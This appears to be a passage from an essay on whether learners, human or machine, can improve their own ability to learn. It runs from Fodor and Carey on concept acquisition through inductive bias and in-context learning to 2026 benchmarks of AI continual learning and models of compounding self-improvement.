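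In 1975 Fodor added that most everyday concepts cannot be defined in terms of simpler ones, so a child could not build them from parts either. The later version of his argument does not need this premise. Anyone who can frame the hypothesis that a bachelor is an unmarried man can think about unmarried men, and in Fodor's view that already amounts to having the concept of a bachelor.

The developmental psychologist Susan Carey rejects the first step. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought* (2014), she points out that many kinds of learning involve no hypotheses. For example, an animal that gets sick after eating an unfamiliar food will avoid it from then on, without having weighed any alternatives.

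Carey's main example is how children learn numbers. A toddler recites "one, two, three, four" like a nursery rhyme. As *How to grow a self* describes, she begins to understand "one" at about two. Over the next year or so she learns "two" and "three", which she can match to small groups she takes in at a glance. Eventually she notices that each word in the list stands for one more object than the word before. She then understands "seven" as exactly one more than six, which neither her rough sense of quantity nor her grasp of small groups could express. Carey calls this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The learner starts with symbols that have almost no meaning for her, learns how they relate to one another, and fills in their meanings later.

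The philosopher Georges Rey objects that a child who notices the pattern must already have been able to represent it. Three or four examples also fit other rules, such as one in which the list starts again after ten, so something in her must have favoured the right rule. Rey concludes that she had the concept all along and has only now begun to use it. Carey replies that Rey counts a child as having any concept she could ever come to have, which makes his claim true of every concept and uninformative about learning.

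*fodor on concepts* (2013) identifies the undisputed part of Fodor's argument, that a learner who tests hypotheses needs a range of possible hypotheses before she starts. Carey shows that the concepts a child can actually think with change a great deal, and that the change takes years of contact with other people and objects. She doesn't show that the new concepts were beyond what the child's original equipment could build.

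Whether a machine can raise its own intelligence hardly depends on who is right about that last point. A programming language with a few basic operations can express every program that any computer can run. If a mind starts with equipment this flexible, Fodor can be right that learning never takes it outside its original range, but that limit will be as loose as the limit on what problems a self-revising program can ever solve. Fodor also says that an unlearned concept need not be innate, since contact with the world might trigger it by some process other than learning. A machine that acquired concepts this way would still depend on its environment for them.

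Learning changes which concepts a limited mind can reach. Suppose a learner has ten basic ideas and can search combinations of three at a time. A concept made of nine basic ideas is out of reach, because there are a billion such combinations. But if the concept consists of three useful parts, each made of three ideas, the learner can find the parts one after another, keep each as a single idea, and then combine them. The four searches take about 6,300 attempts in total. *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition* explains human concept learning by this reuse of learned concepts. The method depends on the parts being useful on their own, since otherwise the learner would have no reason to keep them.

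Chance offers another way around the argument. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, argues that a mind that generates hypotheses at random can hit upon one it could not have framed on purpose, then test it and keep it. Ashby's chess machine did much the same with its Geiger counter.

### Why every learner needs a bias

Inductive bias is machine learning's counterpart to Fodor's fixed range of hypotheses. People often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which the physicist David Wolpert published in 1996, to argue that this bias must be narrow in any usable learner.

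Suppose a learner sees some cases labelled yes or no and must predict the labels of other cases. By the no-free-lunch theorem, if we average its accuracy on the unseen cases over every possible labelling, with equal weight, even a sophisticated neural network scores 50%, the same as every other learner and a coin flip. For example, three unseen cases have eight possible labellings. Whatever the learner predicts for one of these cases, four of the eight labellings agree with it and four do not.

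The result depends mainly on the assumption of equal weight. Giving every labelling equal weight is like tossing a coin for each label, so the cases already seen carry no information about the rest. Nearly all the labellings in the average are patternless, for the same reason that nearly all long strings of bits have no short description. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, but in ours food that was nourishing yesterday is usually nourishing today. So the theorem proves that a learner must expect some worlds more than others, but not that those expectations must be narrow, or that no learner can be better than another at everything people care about.

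In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues found that data from very different fields share a bias towards simplicity, and that neural networks have the same bias. Even a language model with random weights tends to produce simple sequences.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out the extreme case of a broad bias in the 1960s. His ideal learner considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives a program of *n* bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It predicts the outcome whose supporting programs have the most total weight and drops any program that makes a wrong prediction.

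Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data. Whenever the learner gives the true next bit a probability of one half or less, the total remaining weight falls by at least half. That total starts at no more than 1 and never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, because the true program is never ruled out. So the learner makes at most 1,000 such mistakes, however long it predicts. This limit holds for weather, music or anything else that a program of that length can generate.

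Solomonoff's learner is therefore a counterexample to the claim that learning from little data requires a narrow bias, although no computer can carry out its full calculation. Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations, and argues that the result rules out any theorem that would limit all learners to a fixed level. That seems right for limits based on data alone, but it leaves open how much computing power each improvement would take. When computing power is limited, a strong bias may be the only way to learn some things quickly.

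A machine can also learn its bias. In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (2000), Jonathan Baxter analysed a learner that faces many related tasks, such as recognising different people's faces. Part of what it needs is common to all of them, such as how faces look in poor light, and part is specific to each person. With *n* tasks, the number of examples needed per task is roughly proportional to

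*a* + *b*/*n*,

where *a* reflects the difficulty of the specific part and *b* that of the common part. If *a* is 10 and *b* is 1,000, a single task takes 1,010 examples, while 100 tasks take only 20 each. A later task of the same kind takes about 10, because the learner has already acquired the common part.

The learner still needs some initial bias about what the tasks have in common, so this doesn't escape the theorem. But designers can start with a weak bias and let the learner acquire a stronger one from experience. If the tasks change, the acquired bias may become a hindrance, just as the habit of driving on the right is a hindrance in London.

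### Learning to learn

The psychologist Harry Harlow showed this kind of improvement in monkeys in 1949. He put food under one of two objects, gave a monkey several tries with the same pair, and then brought out a new pair. The monkey could only guess on its first try with each pair, but that try always gave it the one bit of information it needed to get the second right. Early on, its second try was not much better than a guess. After a few hundred pairs, it had learned to use the information from the first try and was right on the second about 97% of the time.

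A neural network can acquire a learning method in a similar way. For their 2022 paper *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of worked examples. In the main experiment, each example consisted of 20 numbers and a total, calculated by multiplying each number by its own hidden coefficient and adding the results. Every sequence used new coefficients, so storing those from one sequence didn't help with the next. Training could reduce the network's errors only by making it better at working out coefficients from examples. Afterwards, with its weights frozen, the network could handle new coefficients. It needed about 20 examples, the fewest that can determine 20 unknown coefficients, and did about as well as the standard statistical method.

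Language models develop the same ability, although nobody designs their training this way. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020) only to predict text, but the model could pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its context. Chan, Santoro and colleagues looked for the cause in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). They trained networks to label handwritten characters from many alphabets. Before each question, the network saw eight characters with their labels. It could answer by remembering each character's label in its weights, or by finding a matching character among the eight and copying its label. The researchers then tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, where only the second method works.

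When characters were sampled evenly and independently, the networks only memorised the labels. They learned to use the context when the same character tended to appear several times in one sequence, as a name does in a news story. Using a very large number of different characters also helped, as did varying how each one was drawn and letting the same character have different labels in different sequences. All these changes make memorising less useful.

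Networks that got better at using the context usually got worse at remembering labels. They could do both when a few characters were very common and many were rare, as words are in natural languages. The structure of ordinary text may therefore lead models to learn from context, even if no one intended this. The network's design also matters, because older recurrent networks trained on the same data did not learn to use the context.

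Variety seems to matter more than quantity. Raventós and colleagues (2023) repeated the price experiment in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using a fixed set of price lists. When the set was small, the network treated every new problem as if it used one of the lists it had seen, so it failed when the prices were new. It began to solve problems with new prices once the set was large enough.

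This is the clearest evidence that data from outside can improve learning itself, but the gain has limits. A network trained only on sums of this kind has learned to find prices, and will do badly if the shop starts giving bulk discounts. A language model has a much wider range because its training text contains many more kinds of problem, but nobody knows how to determine the limits of that range in advance.

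### Transfer from one subject to another

Researchers have asked about reasoning models, as they have about schoolchildren, whether practice at one thing helps with others. In 2025 Xie and colleagues trained a model with seven billion weights on 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They report in *Logic-RL* that the model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, more than doubled.

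The puzzles may not have taught the model to reason. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematical model, with random rewards. Its accuracy on a standard mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out habits that the model already had, as in the experiment that trained only 13 numbers. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards.

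Cheng and colleagues compared six subjects in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised other subjects, but they needed direct practice to improve at logic puzzles, simulations and reasoning about tables. The researchers' explanation is that pretraining covers the first group well and the second poorly. If so, much of the apparent transfer again comes from bringing out existing ability, and new abilities stay closer to what the model practised.

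The training method also affects how far a gain spreads. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models and found that, for most of the models that had improved at mathematics, the gain did not carry over to other subjects. They then trained the same model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning also improved the model in other areas, while training it to imitate worked solutions often made it worse in those areas.

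### What would count as greater intelligence

None of these experiments measures intelligence in the sense adopted here, since a model can improve in several subjects without learning any faster. Chollet's definition has a formal version that makes the difference clearer. Simplified, it says that intelligence is the average, over a chosen range of tasks, of

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (priors + experience).

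Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system already contains, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. The difficulty increases as the final test departs further from what the system has practised. Chollet defines these quantities by Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, but the formula shows which changes count as gains in intelligence.

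With skill and difficulty both set to 1, the traveller's score for Spanish before she learned Portuguese was 1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 1, because her priors were 0.1 and she would have needed 0.9 of experience. Now her priors are 0.5 and she needs 0.5 of experience, so her score is still 1. She learns Spanish much faster, but only because she already knows half of it. For Turkish, her priors are 0.1 both before and after. If the experience she needs falls from 1.9 to 1.1, her score rises from 0.5 to about 0.83, which means she has become better at learning languages.

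Harlow's monkeys improved in this way, because knowing which object in one pair hid the food didn't help them with the next pair. SEAL did too when it learned to write better study material, because it then retained more from new passages without knowing more about them beforehand. In both cases the range of tasks was small. Chollet defines intelligence relative to a range of tasks, so a system can become more intelligent over one range while staying the same over another.

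Language models are harder to judge because it is difficult to tell what their training data included. A model that masters a new programming language from its manual may learn quickly, or may have seen many similar languages in pretraining. Chollet's ARC puzzles, including the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, are designed to limit this problem by relying on little more than basic ideas such as objects and counting. Developers can still weaken the test by training a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which increases its prior knowledge along with its score.

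A more direct test would compare a system with an earlier version of itself on unrelated new tasks, after checking that neither version already knows part of the answer. Showing that the environment caused any improvement would also require a third version that had the same computing power over the same period but no outside input.

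## Tests of whether AI systems learn from experience

Two AI systems, one running on Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the other on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered the same 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Each scored 15.0 out of 40 when it could look back at its work on earlier questions. When the researchers cleared the systems' memories before every question, the Gemini system scored 3.5 and the Claude system 6.5. Although their scores with memory were equal, experience had helped the Gemini system more, adding 11.5 points compared with 8.5 for the Claude system.

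Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Continual Learning Bench*, a test released in June 2026. A score that rises over time isn't good evidence of learning either, because the later questions may simply be easier. They therefore ran each system on the same questions with and without its memory, and defined its learning gain as

(score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

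Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did best on the database questions. A correct answer earned one point, minus a fifteenth of a point for every exploratory query, and a wrong answer earned nothing. Claude Code averaged 0.551 points per question with its memory and 0.205 without it. Its gain, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved with memory, was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%. Without the division, a system that already averaged 0.9 could never show a gain above 0.1.

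A system can have a high gain and still score poorly. On a task that involved predicting patients' survival, the system with the largest gain also had the lowest score, because it had scored even lower without its notes.

### Continual Learning Bench

Each of the six tasks is a series of related rounds. A hidden pattern holds across all or part of the series while other things change.

| Task | Rounds | What a system can learn | What changes |
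|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a shop's database | 40 | How the tables store prices, dates and reviews | The database gets a new layout after question 20 |
| Fixing bugs in Python programs | 19 | Where the important code and tests are | A second program replaces the first after nine bugs |
| Monitoring radio channels | 90 | Which channels transmitters use | More channels become active |
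| Predicting survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which traits affect survival | Each new study measures different traits |
| Playing poker | 120 | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Opponents take turns, and some return |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | How fast sales of each type of product grow | Each year's data cover a different city |

The designers chose details that a model could not have learned in pretraining. For instance, the database lists electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. Two or three experts in each field checked that the task was realistic and that a system could learn from one round to the next.

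The effect of memory is clearest in the radio task. A system receives a scan of the signals on the air at one moment and has to report every channel in use, including those silent during the scan. Without memory, all twelve systems scored 19.8 out of 90, because a silent transmitter can't be inferred from a single scan. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 46.2 when it could read all its earlier scans.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gain over the six tasks, 25.4%. It kept its whole history in its context and used no special software for managing memory. Most systems with such software gained less. The fairest comparison is among the GPT-5.4 systems, because Asawa and colleagues ran that model with five kinds of memory.

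| How GPT-5.4 kept its experience | Gain in the paper | Gain on a later leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its whole history in the context | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Mem0, which saves facts and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Codex, which summarises the context when it gets long | 14.6% | 12.0% | $27 |
| An ACE playbook | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |
| A notepad that the model edits | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |

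The later figures are from the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test. The costs and the detailed radio results match those in the paper, so the runs are probably the same and only the method of combining the scores has changed. If so, that change alone doubled the notepad's gain, so small differences in this table mean little. ACE did poorly under either scoring method, though its playbooks had worked well in simulated apps. On the radio task it gained 0.02 points out of 90.

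The newest model on the leaderboard is Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, so the best gain is not a good estimate of what systems could do by December. Snorkel AI is still measuring how well people do on some of the tasks.

Experience sometimes made a system worse. Over 120 hands of poker, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) with no memory of earlier hands, about 340 with its whole history in its context, but only 115 with a notepad. Asawa and colleagues found that memory software often leaves a system with outdated beliefs or with rules drawn from too little evidence.

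In the sales task, one agent overreacted to its latest result. It decided it had overestimated New York's demand for a king-size bed frame, so it predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided it had guessed too low, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. The two rounds it was reacting to had each scored about 0.94 out of 1, so there was little to correct.

An agent in the survival task failed to use evidence it had seen in earlier studies about traits such as family history, which the fifteenth study did not measure. It dismissed the 28 patient groups defined by such traits as belonging to some other study and gave them all the same estimate. In the database task, agents often kept wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after learning that their answers were wrong.

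Asawa and colleagues also looked separately at the first round after each change, when a system can use only its older experience. GPT-5.4, given its whole history, gained almost nothing on these rounds. It adapted once it had feedback on the new situation but carried over little that was useful.

### Learning a board game

Earthborne Rangers is a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks progress in AI, built a test called EBR-bench around it because models were unlikely to have learned the game in training. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results in July. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played the game's opening segment 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook, a card database and a place to keep notes, and were told that only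 the last fifth of their games counted. None improved, and their scores stayed far below those of an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

The models kept making the same tactical mistake of taking too much damage. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who avoids damage gets more turns. The expert lost about 0.6 cards per round, and a player making random moves lost 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1, so they played about eight rounds a day, compared with fifteen for the expert.

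The models also experimented very little. Players build a new deck before each game, and the best deck may score twice as much as the worst, yet every model used one type of deck in at least half of its practice games. Gemini 3.1 Pro even rushed through games 21 to 24 to reach the ones that counted.

Epoch AI also tried giving the models an experienced player's advice. With it, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so part of their trouble was working out the lessons themselves. But they still played much worse than that player. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

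Generality Labs, an auditing firm that Epoch AI had hired, reviewed the test at the end of July. The firm praised the game as a task but argued that the setup made learning harder than necessary. When a model's context fills up, software replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. A model can therefore carry lessons from one game to the next only in these summaries and in its notes. The auditors suggested switching off the summaries and the notes separately to see how much each contributed.

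Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* measures learning by comparing models that play the game ten times with models that play it only twice. It does not compare models with and without summaries because, according to Epoch AI, models need several summaries during a single game and could hardly play without them. The learning score is the better score from the last two games of the ten-game run minus the better score from the two-game run. Counting two games from each run gives the longer run no extra chances to be lucky. At the time of the audit, the learning scores were either negative or indistinguishable from zero.

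Epoch AI rejected most of the auditors' other suggestions. The auditors had noticed that models let contradictions and trivial anecdotes pile up in their notes, and wanted to require models to reorganise their notes regularly. They also wanted the software to warn a model before each summary and to use the same summarising method for every model. Epoch AI answered that keeping good notes and coping with summaries are part of what it wants to measure, and that people normally use each developer's own method. The auditors had also asked for many more playthroughs, but runs of 18 cost more and made little difference.

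These replies are reasonable if the aim is to measure how well a product learns in normal use. They don't show how well the same model could learn with better tools, and Epoch AI agrees that its test probably doesn't measure the upper limit of the model's ability to learn.

For comparison, Epoch AI recruited 15 people through its benchmark developers' personal and professional networks, and two dropped out. Participants played a text version of the game with the same information as the models, and also had up to ten playthroughs. Epoch AI paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, plus bonuses for high scores. The best human score is now 21 out of 21.

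A person can't forget the game and start again, so Epoch AI measured people's learning by comparing their first two games with their last two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early games didn't count, but reviewers who read the records found no sign that anyone had wasted those games. The group had only 13 players, some of whom already knew the game, so it gives a rough reference point and can't represent people in general.

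OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did far better than earlier models. It got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to the Epoch AI staff page of Benjamin Ou, a researcher who worked on the test. It did this by using one overpowered card to avoid much of the game's damage and slow travel. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how strong it was, and the best human player had also relied on it.

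Finding the card was a real discovery, but it shows little about whether a model can learn the rest of the game. Epoch AI has since banned the card, after checking that several other leading models scored about the same without it. Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median human on average and have occasionally matched the best.

Those scores still don't show how much the models learned by playing. By October, in one of the settings Epoch AI tried, Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two. Other leading models gained two to three objectives. Epoch AI has observed that more capable models take better notes and have higher learning scores. The gains are modest compared with the effect of some technical settings. For example, changing when the software summarised GPT-5.5's context changed its score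 by nearly three objectives.

### Games without instructions

Players of ARC-AGI-3 get no rulebook. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions. It has to find out what the objects are, what its actions do and what counts as winning.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs to finish each level. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games. For each level, it took the median number of actions among those who finished. An agent gets 100% only if it finishes every level in no more actions than that median. An agent that tries every possibility may finish a level but will get a low score.

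When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% soon after. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

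In the adapted setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could solve the games. It now finds that once a leading model has learned how a game works, the model usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

This is strong evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game from very little experience. But counting actions does not measure the thinking between them. ARC Prize's standard run of Astra cost $26,098, while people earned about $13 for each game they tried. People also played without a notepad.

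The games are also easier to learn from than most of the real world, because the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player can learn what a button does from one try, but a doctor can rarely tell from one patient's recovery whether a drug works. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's score is not proof of general intelligence.

### Why memory changed the scores so much

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and summarises it when it gets too long. Suppose a model works out that a blue block moves only when a red switch is down, but writes only "pushed block left" in its notes. It may have to rediscover the rule in the standard setup, but in the adapted setup it still has the reasoning that led to the rule.

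Astra's results support this explanation. With its reasoning preserved, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning level ARC Prize allowed. In the standard setup, where it kept only notes, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. On games it solved in both setups, it used about half as many tokens when it could keep its reasoning. It could evidently work out the rules in either setup, but in the standard one it lost much of what it had worked out.

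OpenAI had noticed the same problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level in the standard setup. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it kept its reasoning and summarised long histories. The Decoder reports an overall score of 38.3% with these settings and quotes Chollet's view that such settings are fair if they are available to all users and not designed for the test. Chollet wants developers to report the settings and the cost along with the score.

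Zeng and colleagues went further without changing any model's weights. Their software, Schema, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the second model replayed any game on which the first scored below 80, and the better score counted. Still, Opus 4.8 was one of the models that had failed to improve at Earthborne Rangers, so poor learning in one setup is weak evidence that a model can't learn.

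The approach doesn't require a model from one of the leading companies. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that used an open model on a single graphics card. The entry kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Nobody trained the model's weights on the test games.

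In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It did so in the adapted setup. In the standard setup it scored 70.3%, behind the 81.2% of Claude Fable 5.2, also released in November (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in an adapted setup and 49.8% in the standard one. Because the adapted scores are so close to the maximum, the standard setup now mostly measures how well a model decides what to write down. Models are getting better at this, but most still lose a lot of points in the standard setup.

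Developers have also begun to make models less dependent on their notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new feature of its programming agent Codex that keeps the model's notes and also lets the model search its older contexts. The model can then find a test result that it never wrote down but later needs.

### Working on one task for twelve hours

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are small and artificial. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's AI research group Seed looked for similar learning in 134 realistic tasks, such as analysing scientific data, writing large programs and proving theorems. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. An agent works for at least 12 hours. For feedback, it can run its own tests without limit and submit its work to a separate judge that scores it on hidden cases.

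| Average score after | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

These scores are for the best work so far, so they can never fall. Single tasks improved in fits and starts, but the averages closely followed the curve

S(*t*) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/*t*)^β),

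where S(*t*) is the score after time *t*, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time it takes to get halfway there, and β controls how steep the rise is. Opus 4.8's scores at two, four and eight hours fit a ceiling of about 54, a halfway time of about 50 minutes and a β of about 1.06. This curve predicts 51.3 at twelve hours, exactly what the model scored. It also implies that the model would gain less than three more points however long it continued, unless something else changed.

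In one task, GPT-5.5 used feedback to find and improve the weakest part of its work. It had to use the original detector data to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It submitted 224 versions, but only 27 noticeably improved its best score. The judge scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could see that its estimates of how the two black holes moved were the weakest part. It concentrated on those, and their score rose from 64 to 89 within an hour. Its total score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over the whole run.

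An agent that keeps trying will sometimes improve its best score by luck. To allow for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1.

Luck alone can't explain the 6.9-point difference, but not all of it is due to learning. The continuous runs kept the agent's unfinished work as well as its experience, and an agent that had to keep starting over would get less done even if it remembered everything. A better comparison would give one agent its old files without a record of how it had made them, and another agent the record without the files.

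A longer context helped too. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token context than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve hours. It could save files with either context, so the files didn't fully make up for the shorter one.

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It measures learning speed as the improvement over two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. This improvement grew about eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Newer models didn't all submit more often, but more of their submissions were improvements. Models with similar first attempts can still differ in ability, and a better programmer will improve a program faster even without learning along the way. The trend therefore probably reflects both better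 learning and greater skill at the tasks.

### What remains after the test

The best systems of late 2026 can learn a great deal within a single task, at least when the rules are stable and feedback is plentiful. Evidence that they learn across repeated tasks is weaker. Part of the difference may be due to the age of the models tested, since Continual Learning Bench has results only for older models, and EBR-bench began to show clear gains only with newer ones. Part of it is probably real, because a lesson from one round helps in the next only if the system keeps it, recognises when it applies, and drops it when it is out of date.

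None of the four tests measures lasting change to the system. The models' weights stay the same during each run, and each run starts without the notes from the previous one. Someone could save those notes, and a fresh copy of Opus 5.5 given the first copy's notes on Earthborne Rangers would probably play well from its first game. The notes would preserve useful knowledge, but there is no particular reason to think they would help it learn a different board game faster.

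Researchers could test this by repeating Harlow's experiment with an AI agent. The agent would play 20 unfamiliar games in random order, ten times each, and keep its notes throughout. If its learning gain were larger on the last few games than on the first few, and a copy that lost its notes after each game showed no such rise, experience would have made it a better learner. The improvements in learning between July and October came from Anthropic training a new model, not from Opus 4.8's own practice. The new model, Opus 5.5, gets more out of ten playthroughs than Opus 4.8 did.

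## Whether gains from learning compound

A child who learns to read can learn new words from books, and those words let her read harder books, which teach her more. An AI system might benefit from a similar loop. If experience makes it better at choosing data and designing experiments, its next experiments will teach it more. Forecasts of machines that take themselves far past human ability depend on this loop. The reply to the old objection doesn't depend on it, since a machine that learned something useful and then stopped would still have improved.

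Suppose each unit of gain leads to *b* further units in the next round. One unit at the start then produces *b* more, those produce *b*², and so on. If *b* is below 1, the total is

1 + *b* + *b*² + *b*³ + … = 1/(1 − *b*),

which is 2 when *b* is 0.5 and 10 when *b* is 0.9. When *b* is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the first, so the total has no limit. Above 1, each round adds more than the one before.

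Early on, a loop that dies out is hard to tell from one that runs away. After three rounds, the total is 2.71 if *b* is 0.9 and 3.31 if it is 1.1. After 50 rounds, the totals are about 10 and 1,160.

In existing self-improving systems, *b* seems to be well below 1. The two extra rounds of MetaRSI added 2.8 points and then 1.2, so *b* was about 0.43. If it stayed there, all later rounds together would add only 0.9 points. The Darwin Gödel Machine's improved agents seemed better at making improvements than its first agent, which suggests that *b* was above zero but not that it was close to 1.

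### Ability and surroundings

In 2001 the economist William Dickens and the psychologist James Flynn used such a loop to explain a puzzle about IQ. Twin studies had attributed about three-quarters of the differences in adult IQ to genes, so the environment seemed to have little effect. Yet young Dutch men's average score on one test had risen by about 20 points in 30 years, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

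Dickens and Flynn proposed that ability and environment raise each other. In their basketball example, a boy who is slightly taller and quicker than his classmates enjoys the game more, so he practises more, makes the school team and gets coaching. His small initial advantage becomes a large one. Likewise, a child who finds school a little easier may read more and choose harder classes. If each point of ability leads her to surroundings that add half a point, an advantage of one point grows to two. The whole difference counts as genetic in twin studies, because identical twins who grow up apart start with the same advantage and tend to seek out similar surroundings.

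The model also has a social loop. When many people get better at something, everyone has more skilled people to learn from, so a modest change, such as more demanding jobs, could raise a whole country's scores a lot if it lasts. Dickens and Flynn used this need for lasting change to explain why children's gains from preschool programmes usually fade. When the programme ends, the children go back to surroundings like those they had before.

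The evidence for the model is indirect. The psychologists David Rowe and Joseph Rodgers objected in 2002 that this feedback should have pushed people's scores further apart as the average rose, and they saw no sign of this. A rising average also does not sustain itself. In Norway, army test scores rose for decades and then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that the fall also appears between brothers, so the cause is probably environmental. If the loop exists in people, it amplifies both good and bad effects of their environment and then levels off.

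### Knowledge that outlasts its owners

What one person learns can also help the next. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they inherit writing, algebra and microscopes. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this cumulative culture to a ratchet, because each generation can start where the last one stopped. Chimpanzees learn from one another too, for instance how to crack nuts with stones, but their techniques show little sign of becoming more elaborate over the generations.

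Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen reproduced the effect on a small scale in 2008. Volunteers made paper planes after watching others make theirs, and newcomers replaced the earlier members of each group every few minutes. A group's later planes generally flew further than its first ones, although nobody had practised for long.

A community can become better at learning while its members' brains stay the same, because some inherited knowledge makes people better at learning. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, and researchers isolated the virus about two years later. In January 2020, Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus eleven days after the first public report of the outbreak. They weren't necessarily cleverer than the earlier researchers, but they had much better methods, which also work on other viruses.

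Hall bases his case for open-ended improvement on the scientific community. A scientist stores new memories slowly, can hold only so many, and eventually dies. The community has none of these limits, and Hall sees no upper bound on what it can learn in the long run. A scientist may also hold on to a mistaken assumption for life, but others try different ones, so the community can search through possible assumptions until it finds one that fits. Hall concludes that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community, and that this machine could improve without limit.

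A group can keep learning after every one of its members has stopped, which answers much of the evidence against compounding gains. Hall lists the opposing arguments that chimpanzees learn only up to a ceiling and that no human has ever gone through runaway self-improvement, but both facts concern individuals.

But the number of researchers was also growing exponentially during the exponential scientific progress that Hall treats as positive feedback. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If *b* were below 1 and society kept adding to the effort from outside, we would expect steady progress that needs ever more people. Science also draws on observations from telescopes, laboratories and patients, so its record doesn't show what scientists could have learned by thought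 alone.

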